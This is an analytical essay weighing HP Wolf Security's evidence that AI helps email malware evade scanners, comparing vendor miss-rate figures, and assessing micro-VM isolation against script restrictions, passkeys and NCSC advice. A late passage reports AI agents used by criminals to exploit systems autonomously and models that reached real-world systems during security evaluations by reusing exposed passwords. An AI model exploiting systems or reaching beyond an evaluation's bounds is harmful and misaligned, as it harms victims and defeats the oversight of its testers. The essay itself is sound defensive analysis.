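AI could still have helped to write the invoice or the email around it, and a scanner that looks for clumsy wording might then have been less likely to flag the email. That is a reasonable guess, but HP's evidence is about scripts.

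### Five years of the same figure

If AI helped attackers get past email scanners, one might expect HP's figure to rise as more criminals started using it. The table gives the figure for 16 of the 20 quarters between July 2021 and June 2026. Most values since spring 2023 include the words "at least".

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | 12% | 13% |
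| 2022 | – | 14% | – | 13% |
| 2023 | 14% | 12% | – | 14% |
| 2024 | 12% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| 2025 | – | 13% | 11% | 14% |
| 2026 | 11% | 10% | | |

The figure has stayed between 10% and 14% throughout. It was already 12% in the summer of 2021, according to the HP release that COPA carried, more than a year before ChatGPT launched. The 14% in the March 2026 report matches earlier values. BTA, a trade association, passed on the same figure in 2022, and HP reported it again for the end of 2023. The four values up to the end of 2022 average 13%, compared with about 12% for the twelve since then.

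The gateway figure was lowest in the latest quarter, April to June 2026, when AI tools were better and more widely used than ever. *HP warns of AI lures & QR phishing targeting crypto* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives it as at least 10%. HP's reports of AI use also don't coincide with the figure's peaks. In its January 2025 edition, HP Wolf Security wrote that one campaign showed a rise in AI-assisted malware development, but the gateway figure fell from 12% to 11% in the quarter that edition covered.

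AI is also an unlikely explanation for the rise from 11% to 14% at the end of 2025. Suppose AI had helped to make a tenth of the emailed threats, and the rest still passed scanners at the old rate of 11%. For the overall rate to reach 14%, 41% of the AI-assisted threats would have had to pass. The overall rate was back at 11% three months later, so the AI-assisted threats would have had to lose their whole advantage in that time.

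The change could also have a more ordinary explanation. Criminals email malware to many people at once, so one campaign that a popular scanner missed could move the figure by a few points. A new group of customers, or a change in the scanners that existing customers use, could have the same effect.

Email has meanwhile become a less common route for attacks. It delivered 89% of the malware in HP's data in the third quarter of 2021 and 57% of the threats in the first quarter of 2026. Combined with the gateway figures, these shares mean that, as far as HP knew, about 11 of every 100 threats had passed an email scanner in 2021 and about 6 in early 2026.

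AI may still be helping attackers get through. Scanner makers have been improving their products too, and if both sides improved at the same pace, the figure would stay flat. HP's data also miss attacks that move from the PC to a phone, because Sure Click runs on Windows. Lagonsin describes PDFs that blur their contents "for security" and ask the reader to scan a QR code, which opens a fake login page on the victim's phone. But the figure hasn't risen in five years, so it isn't evidence that AI has made email attacks better at evading scanners.

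### What the email companies count

Companies that filter email see the messages they block and some of the ones they miss, so they can measure evasion better than HP can. Microsoft (2026) reports a year of quarterly comparisons between its own filter, Defender, and competitors' products. It counts a threat as missed if the filter didn't detect it before delivery, and gives the number of serious threats missed per 1,000 users.

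Between February and April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer of these threats than the next-best gateway product. Some companies run a second vendor's product on top of Defender, which improved detection of malicious messages by only 0.13% on average and removal of promotional email by about 17%.

Microsoft's measure is clearly defined, unlike HP's. But it is a rate per user, not per attack, so it would rise if attackers sent more email, even if the filters caught the same share. It also leaves out any threat that nobody noticed. The same problem affects Microsoft's claim that Defender handles about 96% of the removal of malicious messages after delivery, up from about 71% a quarter earlier. This seems to be Defender's share of the messages that some product removed, so a message that every product missed would not lower it.

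Microsoft also has an interest in the result, as its competitors do in theirs. Proofpoint, which sells email security, uses a similar measure and gets a different ranking:

| Email filter | Advanced threats missed per 1,000 users in a year, by Proofpoint's count |
|---|---|
| Google | 505 |
| Barracuda | 494 |
| Mimecast | 455 |
| Microsoft | 408 |
| Trend Micro | 320 |
| Cisco | 238 |

In Microsoft's comparison, Microsoft missed the fewest threats. In Proofpoint's comparison, Microsoft missed about 70% more than Cisco. Each company counts the threats that its own tools detect, so a competitor's misses are easier to find than its own. Proofpoint's data also seem to come from trials of its product, and companies that are happy with their filter are less likely to try another.

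Phishing made up 70.5% of the threats that Proofpoint found had got past Microsoft's filter. Malware, the subject of HP's report, made up 22.3%, or roughly 91 emails per 1,000 users a year. Most of what got through tried to trick people into handing over a password, which doesn't require an infection script.

Neither company's count separates AI-assisted attacks from the rest, and nor do Microsoft's figures on attack volume. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, and the monthly number fell from 2.9 billion in January to 2.6 billion in March. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) then reports a sharp rise at the end of September. The timing fits the NCSC's warning that AI-driven attacks had increased since that month, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The figures count only emails that Microsoft caught, so a rise could mean more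 attacks, better detection or both.

Virus Bulletin's testers examined why particular messages got through. One of their examples, from August 2026, closely resembles the invoice campaign HP described. It was a German email about an overdue payment, with a link instead of an attachment. The link led to a page that quietly checked the visitor's browser and then redirected it to OpenSea, a legitimate marketplace for digital collectibles. The attackers in HP's report similarly redirected their victims to Booking.com.

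Răileanu and Luca think the email got past many filters because it looked like a plain business notice, came from a sender that passed the usual identity checks, and hid its real destination from automated scanners. They don't mention AI, and either a model or a German speaker could have written the text.

### HP's best reply

HP could answer that a miss rate of 0.03% doesn't help a company where an employee has just opened one of the missed files. Every threat in Sure Click's data had reached a user, and the 14% figure is a minimum. The attackers in the March report used old tricks that, as Holland says, still work. A company may therefore want another layer of protection even if its existing defences aren't getting worse.

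HP's argument about quick repackaging, which Digital IT News reported, is most plausible for the simplest kind of detection, which compares a file's hash with a list of known malware. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. If an attacker can easily make a new version for every victim, the files will rarely match the list.

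But criminals could evade detection long before they had AI. HP found that 29% of the malware it captured was previously unknown, IT-Online reported in early 2021. HP put this down to obfuscation and packers, programs that wrap malware in a new outer layer. On average, antivirus companies took 8.8 days to learn the hash of a new threat.

HP kept publishing these measures for a while, and they improved. By the third quarter of 2021, only 12% of the malware was previously unknown. In the first quarter of 2022, according to HP Wolf Security, 9% of threats had an unknown hash when Sure Click isolated them, and the average delay had fallen to 79 hours.

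If AI is now overwhelming signature-based tools, the effect should appear in these two measures. The share of unknown files should have risen well above 9%, and a rise that began after 2022 would support HP's case far better than the gateway figure does. HP left both measures out of its reports for early 2023 and early 2026.

The 9% figure also means that other security tools already had the hashes of 91% of the threats Sure Click caught that quarter, although HP introduces its data as threats that have evaded detection tools. Sure Click contains files whether or not they look suspicious, so a catch doesn't show that the antivirus software on the same PC would have missed the file. The customer's own antivirus may not have been among the tools that had the hash, and the four-year-old figures may not describe today's malware. Still, ordinary detection would probably have stopped a good part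 of what Sure Click contained.

### Designing a fair comparison

To find out whether AI helps attacks get through, researchers need to know how many attacks there were, how many the defences missed, and which ones involved AI. Virus Bulletin's methods already provide the first two. In a test of products that companies add to Microsoft 365, Virus Bulletin (2026) uses a live stream of real email and sets aside the messages that Microsoft 365 stopped on its own. The testers then run every product on the same remaining messages to measure what each adds to Microsoft 365's own filtering.

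A test of AI's effect would compare miss rates for similar emails from the same weeks, such as fake invoices written by a model and fake invoices written by a person. Without that matching, a difference in miss rates might have another cause. For instance, if criminals mostly use AI for emails with links, and scanners miss malicious links more often than malicious attachments, AI-written emails would get through more often even if using AI made no difference.

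The test would also have to be very large, because good scanners miss so few phishing emails. At Bitdefender's rate, 10,000 phishing emails produce about 3 misses. If AI doubled that to 6, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need around 80,000 AI-written phishing emails and as many human-written ones to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. Microsoft and Google handle enough email for this, but they would have to know which messages AI wrote.

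Researchers can be sure which samples are AI-written by making them themselves. In a sealed laboratory, they would have a model rewrite a few hundred existing malware samples, and they would run a copy of each original through an ordinary packer. After checking that every version still worked, they would test the originals, the rewrites and the packed copies against the same security products on the same day.

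The packed copies show whether the model's rewriting evades detection better than a tool criminals already had. Suppose the products catch 95% of the originals and only 70% of the rewritten versions. If they also catch 70% of the packed copies, the model has only matched that tool, but if they catch 90%, AI has given attackers an advantage. Repeating the test a week later would show whether the advantage had lasted.

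The products should run as they would on an office PC, with behaviour monitoring switched on, because a rewritten password stealer still has to steal passwords, and the monitoring may detect that. The result would show how much AI can help an attacker who uses it well, which may be more than it helps most attackers.

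## Isolation or better detection?

HP offers Sure Click as a way to make malicious files harmless without having to recognise them, whether a person or an AI wrote them. In comments that Digital IT News published in March, Pratt said that isolating untrusted attachments and links can "remove an entire class of risk". He is broadly right about that class, but many attacks fall outside it.

### How Sure Click would break the invoice chain

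An ordinary virtual machine behaves like a complete second computer and can take a while to start. Sure Click uses much smaller ones, called micro-VMs. Techspective's *Analyzing How Attackers Weaponize Trusted Software*, an enthusiastic article about HP's products, explains that each document or web link opens in its own micro-VM. When the user closes the document or browser tab, Sure Click destroys the micro-VM and any malware in it. The PC's hardware enforces the separation, so malware that takes over a whole micro-VM should still be unable to reach the real copy of Windows, the user's files or the company network.

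If Maria, the bookkeeper with the unpaid bill, had Sure Click, the PDF and the hijacked website would open in micro-VMs. If she then opened the script, PowerShell, the loader and XWorm would run as the attackers intended, but on a nearly empty virtual computer with nothing worth stealing.

The hijacked website's good reputation and the detour to Booking.com would make no difference to Sure Click, which is also in place when a real user downloads the malware. HP Wolf Security (2026) describes a PDF campaign from early 2026 that put the malicious download behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The website gave the malware only to visitors who seemed genuine, so an automated scanner that followed the link would probably have found nothing.

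All this depends on the script opening in a micro-VM. In the June edition's small print, HP lists Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files as supported attachments, along with several browsers. Scripts aren't on the list, but HP counts them among the threats Sure Click catches, so Sure Click must isolate more than the listed file types. The list may be out of date, since it includes Internet Explorer, which Microsoft retired in 2022. A buyer should ask HP whether Sure Click isolates the file types and browsers the buyer's staff use.

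### Sixty billion activities and no reported breaches

HP's main evidence that isolation works is its track record. In June, HP wrote that Sure Click had isolated more than 60 billion risky activities, with "zero reported breaches resulting from those isolated activities". Lagonsin repeats the claim in an article about the September edition.

In a footnote, HP describes the claim as "assumptions" based on an internal analysis of customer reports and the installed base (the PCs that have the software). The figure of zero therefore depends on what customers noticed and told HP.

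The count would miss a breach if nobody noticed it, if investigators blamed something else, or if the customer kept quiet. Malware that escaped from a micro-VM would also have escaped the software recording it, which would make the escape harder to trace. If customers traced and reported one escape in ten, HP would still have a 12% chance of hearing about none of 20 escapes. The record is therefore good evidence against hundreds of escapes, but not against a handful.

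The figure of 60 billion files and pages is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them were presumably harmless. If one in a million was malicious, Sure Click has contained 60,000 attacks. That would still be a good record, and HP could make it more convincing by publishing the actual number of attacks.

Most of those attacks probably didn't try to escape the virtual machine. XWorm and Formbook steal from whatever computer they land on, and escaping usually requires a rare and valuable software flaw. Researchers have broken out of other companies' virtual machines at hacking contests. HP's record is much better evidence about mass-market malware than about skilled attackers, who can increasingly use AI models to look for such flaws. Paying an independent team to try to break out of Sure Click would provide better evidence about skilled attackers.

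Some malware checks where it is running. HP's June edition describes ransomware called Global Group that compares the programs running on a PC with a list of names, looking for signs of a virtual machine or an analyst's test system. Techspective claims that malware in a micro-VM carries out its full attack because it mistakes the micro-VM for a real PC, but malware that makes this check may do nothing. The user is safe while the file stays isolated, but somebody may release it because it did nothing harmful in the micro-VM.

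### Files that have to come out

Someone who downloads Microsoft Teams wants to keep using it. A program installed in a disposable virtual machine is lost when the machine is discarded, so the user or an administrator eventually has to install it on the real PC. The fake Teams installer contains the real Teams, which makes them more likely to approve it.

Lagonsin describes a similar problem in the September edition. Attackers advertised AI trading agents to cryptocurrency owners. The program they delivered looked for wallet extensions such as Coinbase and MetaMask in the victim's browser and replaced them with fakes that stole logins. A real trading agent would need access to the owner's wallet, so a victim who believed the advert had a good reason to take the program out of isolation.

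Attackers can also avoid malware. In the first quarter of 2026, HP found them installing LogMeIn and ScreenConnect, which IT departments use to repair employees' PCs remotely. In the LogMeIn campaign, a tax-themed PDF led the victim to a password-protected archive containing a script labelled as a tax summary. The script downloaded the official LogMeIn installer and opened a fake tax document as a distraction. Windows then displayed a permission prompt, and if the victim accepted it, LogMeIn connected the PC to an account the attackers controlled.

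Detection tools have trouble spotting an attack that uses LogMeIn because it is a genuine, signed program that communicates with its maker's own servers. HP says Sure Click stopped the attack, which is plausible, since the attackers would have controlled little more than a micro-VM. But isolation wouldn't help if someone posing as the help desk phoned an employee and talked them through installing LogMeIn on the real PC. HP advises companies to prepare for attackers who get in, and recommends another of its products, Sure Access Enterprise, to separate sensitive applications from the rest of the PC.

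ClickFix attacks get users to run the malware themselves. A web page with a fake CAPTCHA copies a command to the clipboard and tells the visitor to paste it into Windows. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) reports that ClickFix accounted for 47% of the attacks in Microsoft's notifications the year before. HP Wolf Security says its software stopped the ClickFix campaigns it saw. Isolation can stop such an attack only if the command stays inside the micro-VM, because a command that reaches Windows outside it runs with the user's access.

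### Stolen passwords and the phone in the user's hand

Isolating a fake login page doesn't by itself stop the user from typing a password into it. In the QR-code campaign from HP's September edition, Sure Click would open the PDF safely and display the QR code, but the victim would then scan it with a phone, where Sure Click isn't running.

Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* describes a campaign, still going in late June, in which attackers sent PDFs generated automatically for each victim, with QR codes that led to fake Microsoft 365 login pages. When they captured a login, they tried to get into the account, created inbox rules to avoid discovery, used the company's own SharePoint to host malicious documents, and sent phishing emails to more people inside and outside the company. They could do all of this without putting malware on the victim's PC.

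James Wright, who had Pratt's job title at HP by September, said security had to work across all the devices and applications people use. He recommended "a zero-trust approach built around isolation and containment". He is right about the problem, but a micro-VM on a Windows PC can't contain a web page on a phone. Passkeys would do more against fake websites. A passkey is a login stored on the user's device, and it works only with the genuine website, so the user has no password to give to a fake one.

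### What isolation costs

Pratt said in December 2025 that isolation protects companies "without adding friction for users", as Digital IT News reported. That is the seller's view, and customers have to pay for licences, PCs powerful enough to run the micro-VMs, and staff time to manage them and deal with files that don't open properly.

An invented example shows which of those might matter most. A company has 1,000 employees who each open 20 outside files a day, and isolation adds two seconds to each file. That adds up to about 11 hours of waiting a day, but only 40 seconds per person, which few people would notice. If one file in 200 doesn't work in isolation, the help desk gets 100 requests a day, and at five minutes each they take more than eight hours. An overworked help desk is also likely to release files without checking them closely, which would let a fake installer through.

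The alternatives also have drawbacks. Restricting scripts can break the IT department's own tools, lists of approved programs need updating, and someone has to read the alerts from detection software. A small firm like Maria's may find it easier to buy isolation than to hire an analyst.

### The NCSC's case for ordinary defences

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), published by the NCSC on 24 November 2026, reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 22 September, Martin (2026) had written in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

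The NCSC attributes the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model run hacking tools and use the results to choose its next step. Developers made them for authorised security tests, but criminals now use them for break-ins. Martin reports that ARTEX is getting the most attention. The NCSC also names Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon.

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the NCSC found an AI agent with such a framework can go from discovering a weakness to exploiting it in minutes. The agent tries every login and entry point it finds and learns from error messages. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that attackers keep costs down by using open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some victims suffered outages, and others had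 their systems compromised.

CyberScoop also reports a CrowdStrike case that shows an agent may need little direction. An attacker asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without saying how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw. Such flaws let an outsider slip commands to a website's database, and web developers have known how to prevent them for more than twenty years.

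The NCSC saw attackers exploit equally familiar weaknesses: passwords and keys that programmers had left in shared code, default passwords, missing login checks, mistakes in the files that set up cloud systems, and poorly protected connections between programs. It advises defenders to patch known flaws, correct those mistakes, limit how many requests each account can make, and watch for rapid retries and unusual volumes of traffic. The frameworks' activity is conspicuous, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

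It concluded that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice", together with zero trust and carefully applied technical controls. Zero trust here means checking every request for access, even those from inside the company's network. Wright uses the term more narrowly, to recommend isolation.

The attacks the NCSC describes hit internet-facing systems and don't require an employee to open a file, so Sure Click has nothing to isolate. For the same reason, the NCSC's "nearly everything" doesn't cover fake invoices. But the assessment still matters to a company deciding what to pay for first. The Hacker News cites Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Isolating email attachments would do little to stop most of those breaches.

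Even the most capable models often exploit basic security lapses. In his September article, Martin writes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

Organisations have known about these precautions for years and many still don't take them, which weakens the NCSC's argument. KBY Technologies reports that by 1 December the agency wanted IT teams to patch within hours, which is a lot to ask of a company that has left flaws open for years. Software can't fully make up for this yet. Chismon warned in September that automated defences would struggle to keep pace with AI-enabled attacks. Isolation has an advantage here because, once it is working, it protects an employee who clicks on something malicious without anyone having to react in time.

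### Which defences fit the three campaigns

Several ordinary measures would have worked against the campaigns in HP's March report.

| Defence | Fake invoice | Flat-pack campaigns | Fake Teams installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Contains the attack if the script opens in a micro-VM | Contains the attack if the attachment opens in a micro-VM | Contains the installer until somebody releases it |
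| Script restrictions | Stop the JavaScript or PowerShell | Stop the script or PowerShell | Little effect |
| Application control | Limited, because PowerShell is part of Windows | Limited, for the same reason | Blocks the installer, unless the rules trust any signed program |
| Behavioural detection | Good chance | Good chance | Some chance, though a signed program gives cover |
| Official download sources | No effect | No effect | Remove the need to search for Teams |

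Script restrictions are probably the best value against the invoice campaign. An IT department can set Windows to open JavaScript files in a text editor, so that double-clicking one shows the code instead of running it. It can also limit PowerShell for ordinary employees, few of whom need it. That would interfere with the flat-pack campaigns too, since they depend on PowerShell.

The Hacker News reports that Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents and found that 84% of the serious ones involved programs already on the machine. Bitdefender sells software for restricting such programs. The figure suggests that PowerShell and similar tools deserve attention, but it doesn't show that restricting them would have prevented those incidents.

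Application control allows only approved programs to run, so its value depends on the rules for approving them. A rule that trusts every validly signed program would let the attackers' copy of CapCut run. The rules should also cover libraries. In a ClickFix campaign in HP's June edition, a genuine signed copy of Python loaded an unsigned malicious library. A rule that required libraries to be signed would have blocked that library.

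Although Techspective is enthusiastic about isolation, it puts two older measures first: removing employees' administrator rights and controlling what they can install. Either could have stopped the LogMeIn campaign at the Windows permission prompt.

Behavioural detection looks for suspicious actions, such as a script starting PowerShell and a new program then reading the browser's saved passwords. It can recognise these actions even in malware that nobody has seen before. This is becoming more useful. Threat analysts told CyberScoop that attackers increasingly build custom malware for each target, which makes it harder to track by family. But the software can act only after it detects some bad behaviour, and a password stealer may need only a few seconds to work.

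The cheapest measure is an internal catalogue of approved software. An employee who gets Teams from the catalogue has no reason to search for it, so they won't see the fake website.

### What a fair trial would compare

Isolation and detection cover different failures. Isolation is strongest with files and links from strangers, which people have to open before anyone can be sure they are safe. Detection and application control still work after somebody has released a file from isolation, and passkeys and patching deal with attacks that involve no file. In December 2025, Pratt called isolation "a safety net" for the threats that detection misses. That description is easier to defend than his claim in March that detection can't keep up.

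A fair trial of isolation would randomly assign PCs within the same companies to two groups. One group would have well-configured ordinary defences, including script restrictions and behavioural detection, and the other would have the same defences plus isolation. Comparing companies that bought Sure Click with companies that didn't would be a poor test, because the buyers may be more careful in other ways too. To find out whether to buy isolation or the other defences first, researchers would need a third group with isolation and only basic antivirus software.

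Investigators would examine all the PCs in the same way, without relying on alerts from the products under test. They would count infections of the real Windows, accounts stolen on any device, and the time and money spent on each approach. If malware infected 1% of the PCs with ordinary defences in a year and isolation halved that, the trial would need about 4,700 PCs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if infections came in clusters. HP draws its data from millions of PCs, so a trial of this size should be possible.

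HP could get a partial answer sooner by taking every malicious file that Sure Click caught in one week and opening each on a test PC with good ordinary defences but no isolation. The share that stole something or gave an attacker control would show how much protection isolation had added against those files. If that share were 1%, a company might reasonably spend the money on patching and passkeys first. If it were 30%, Pratt would have much better evidence for isolation than a count of emails that got past a scanner.
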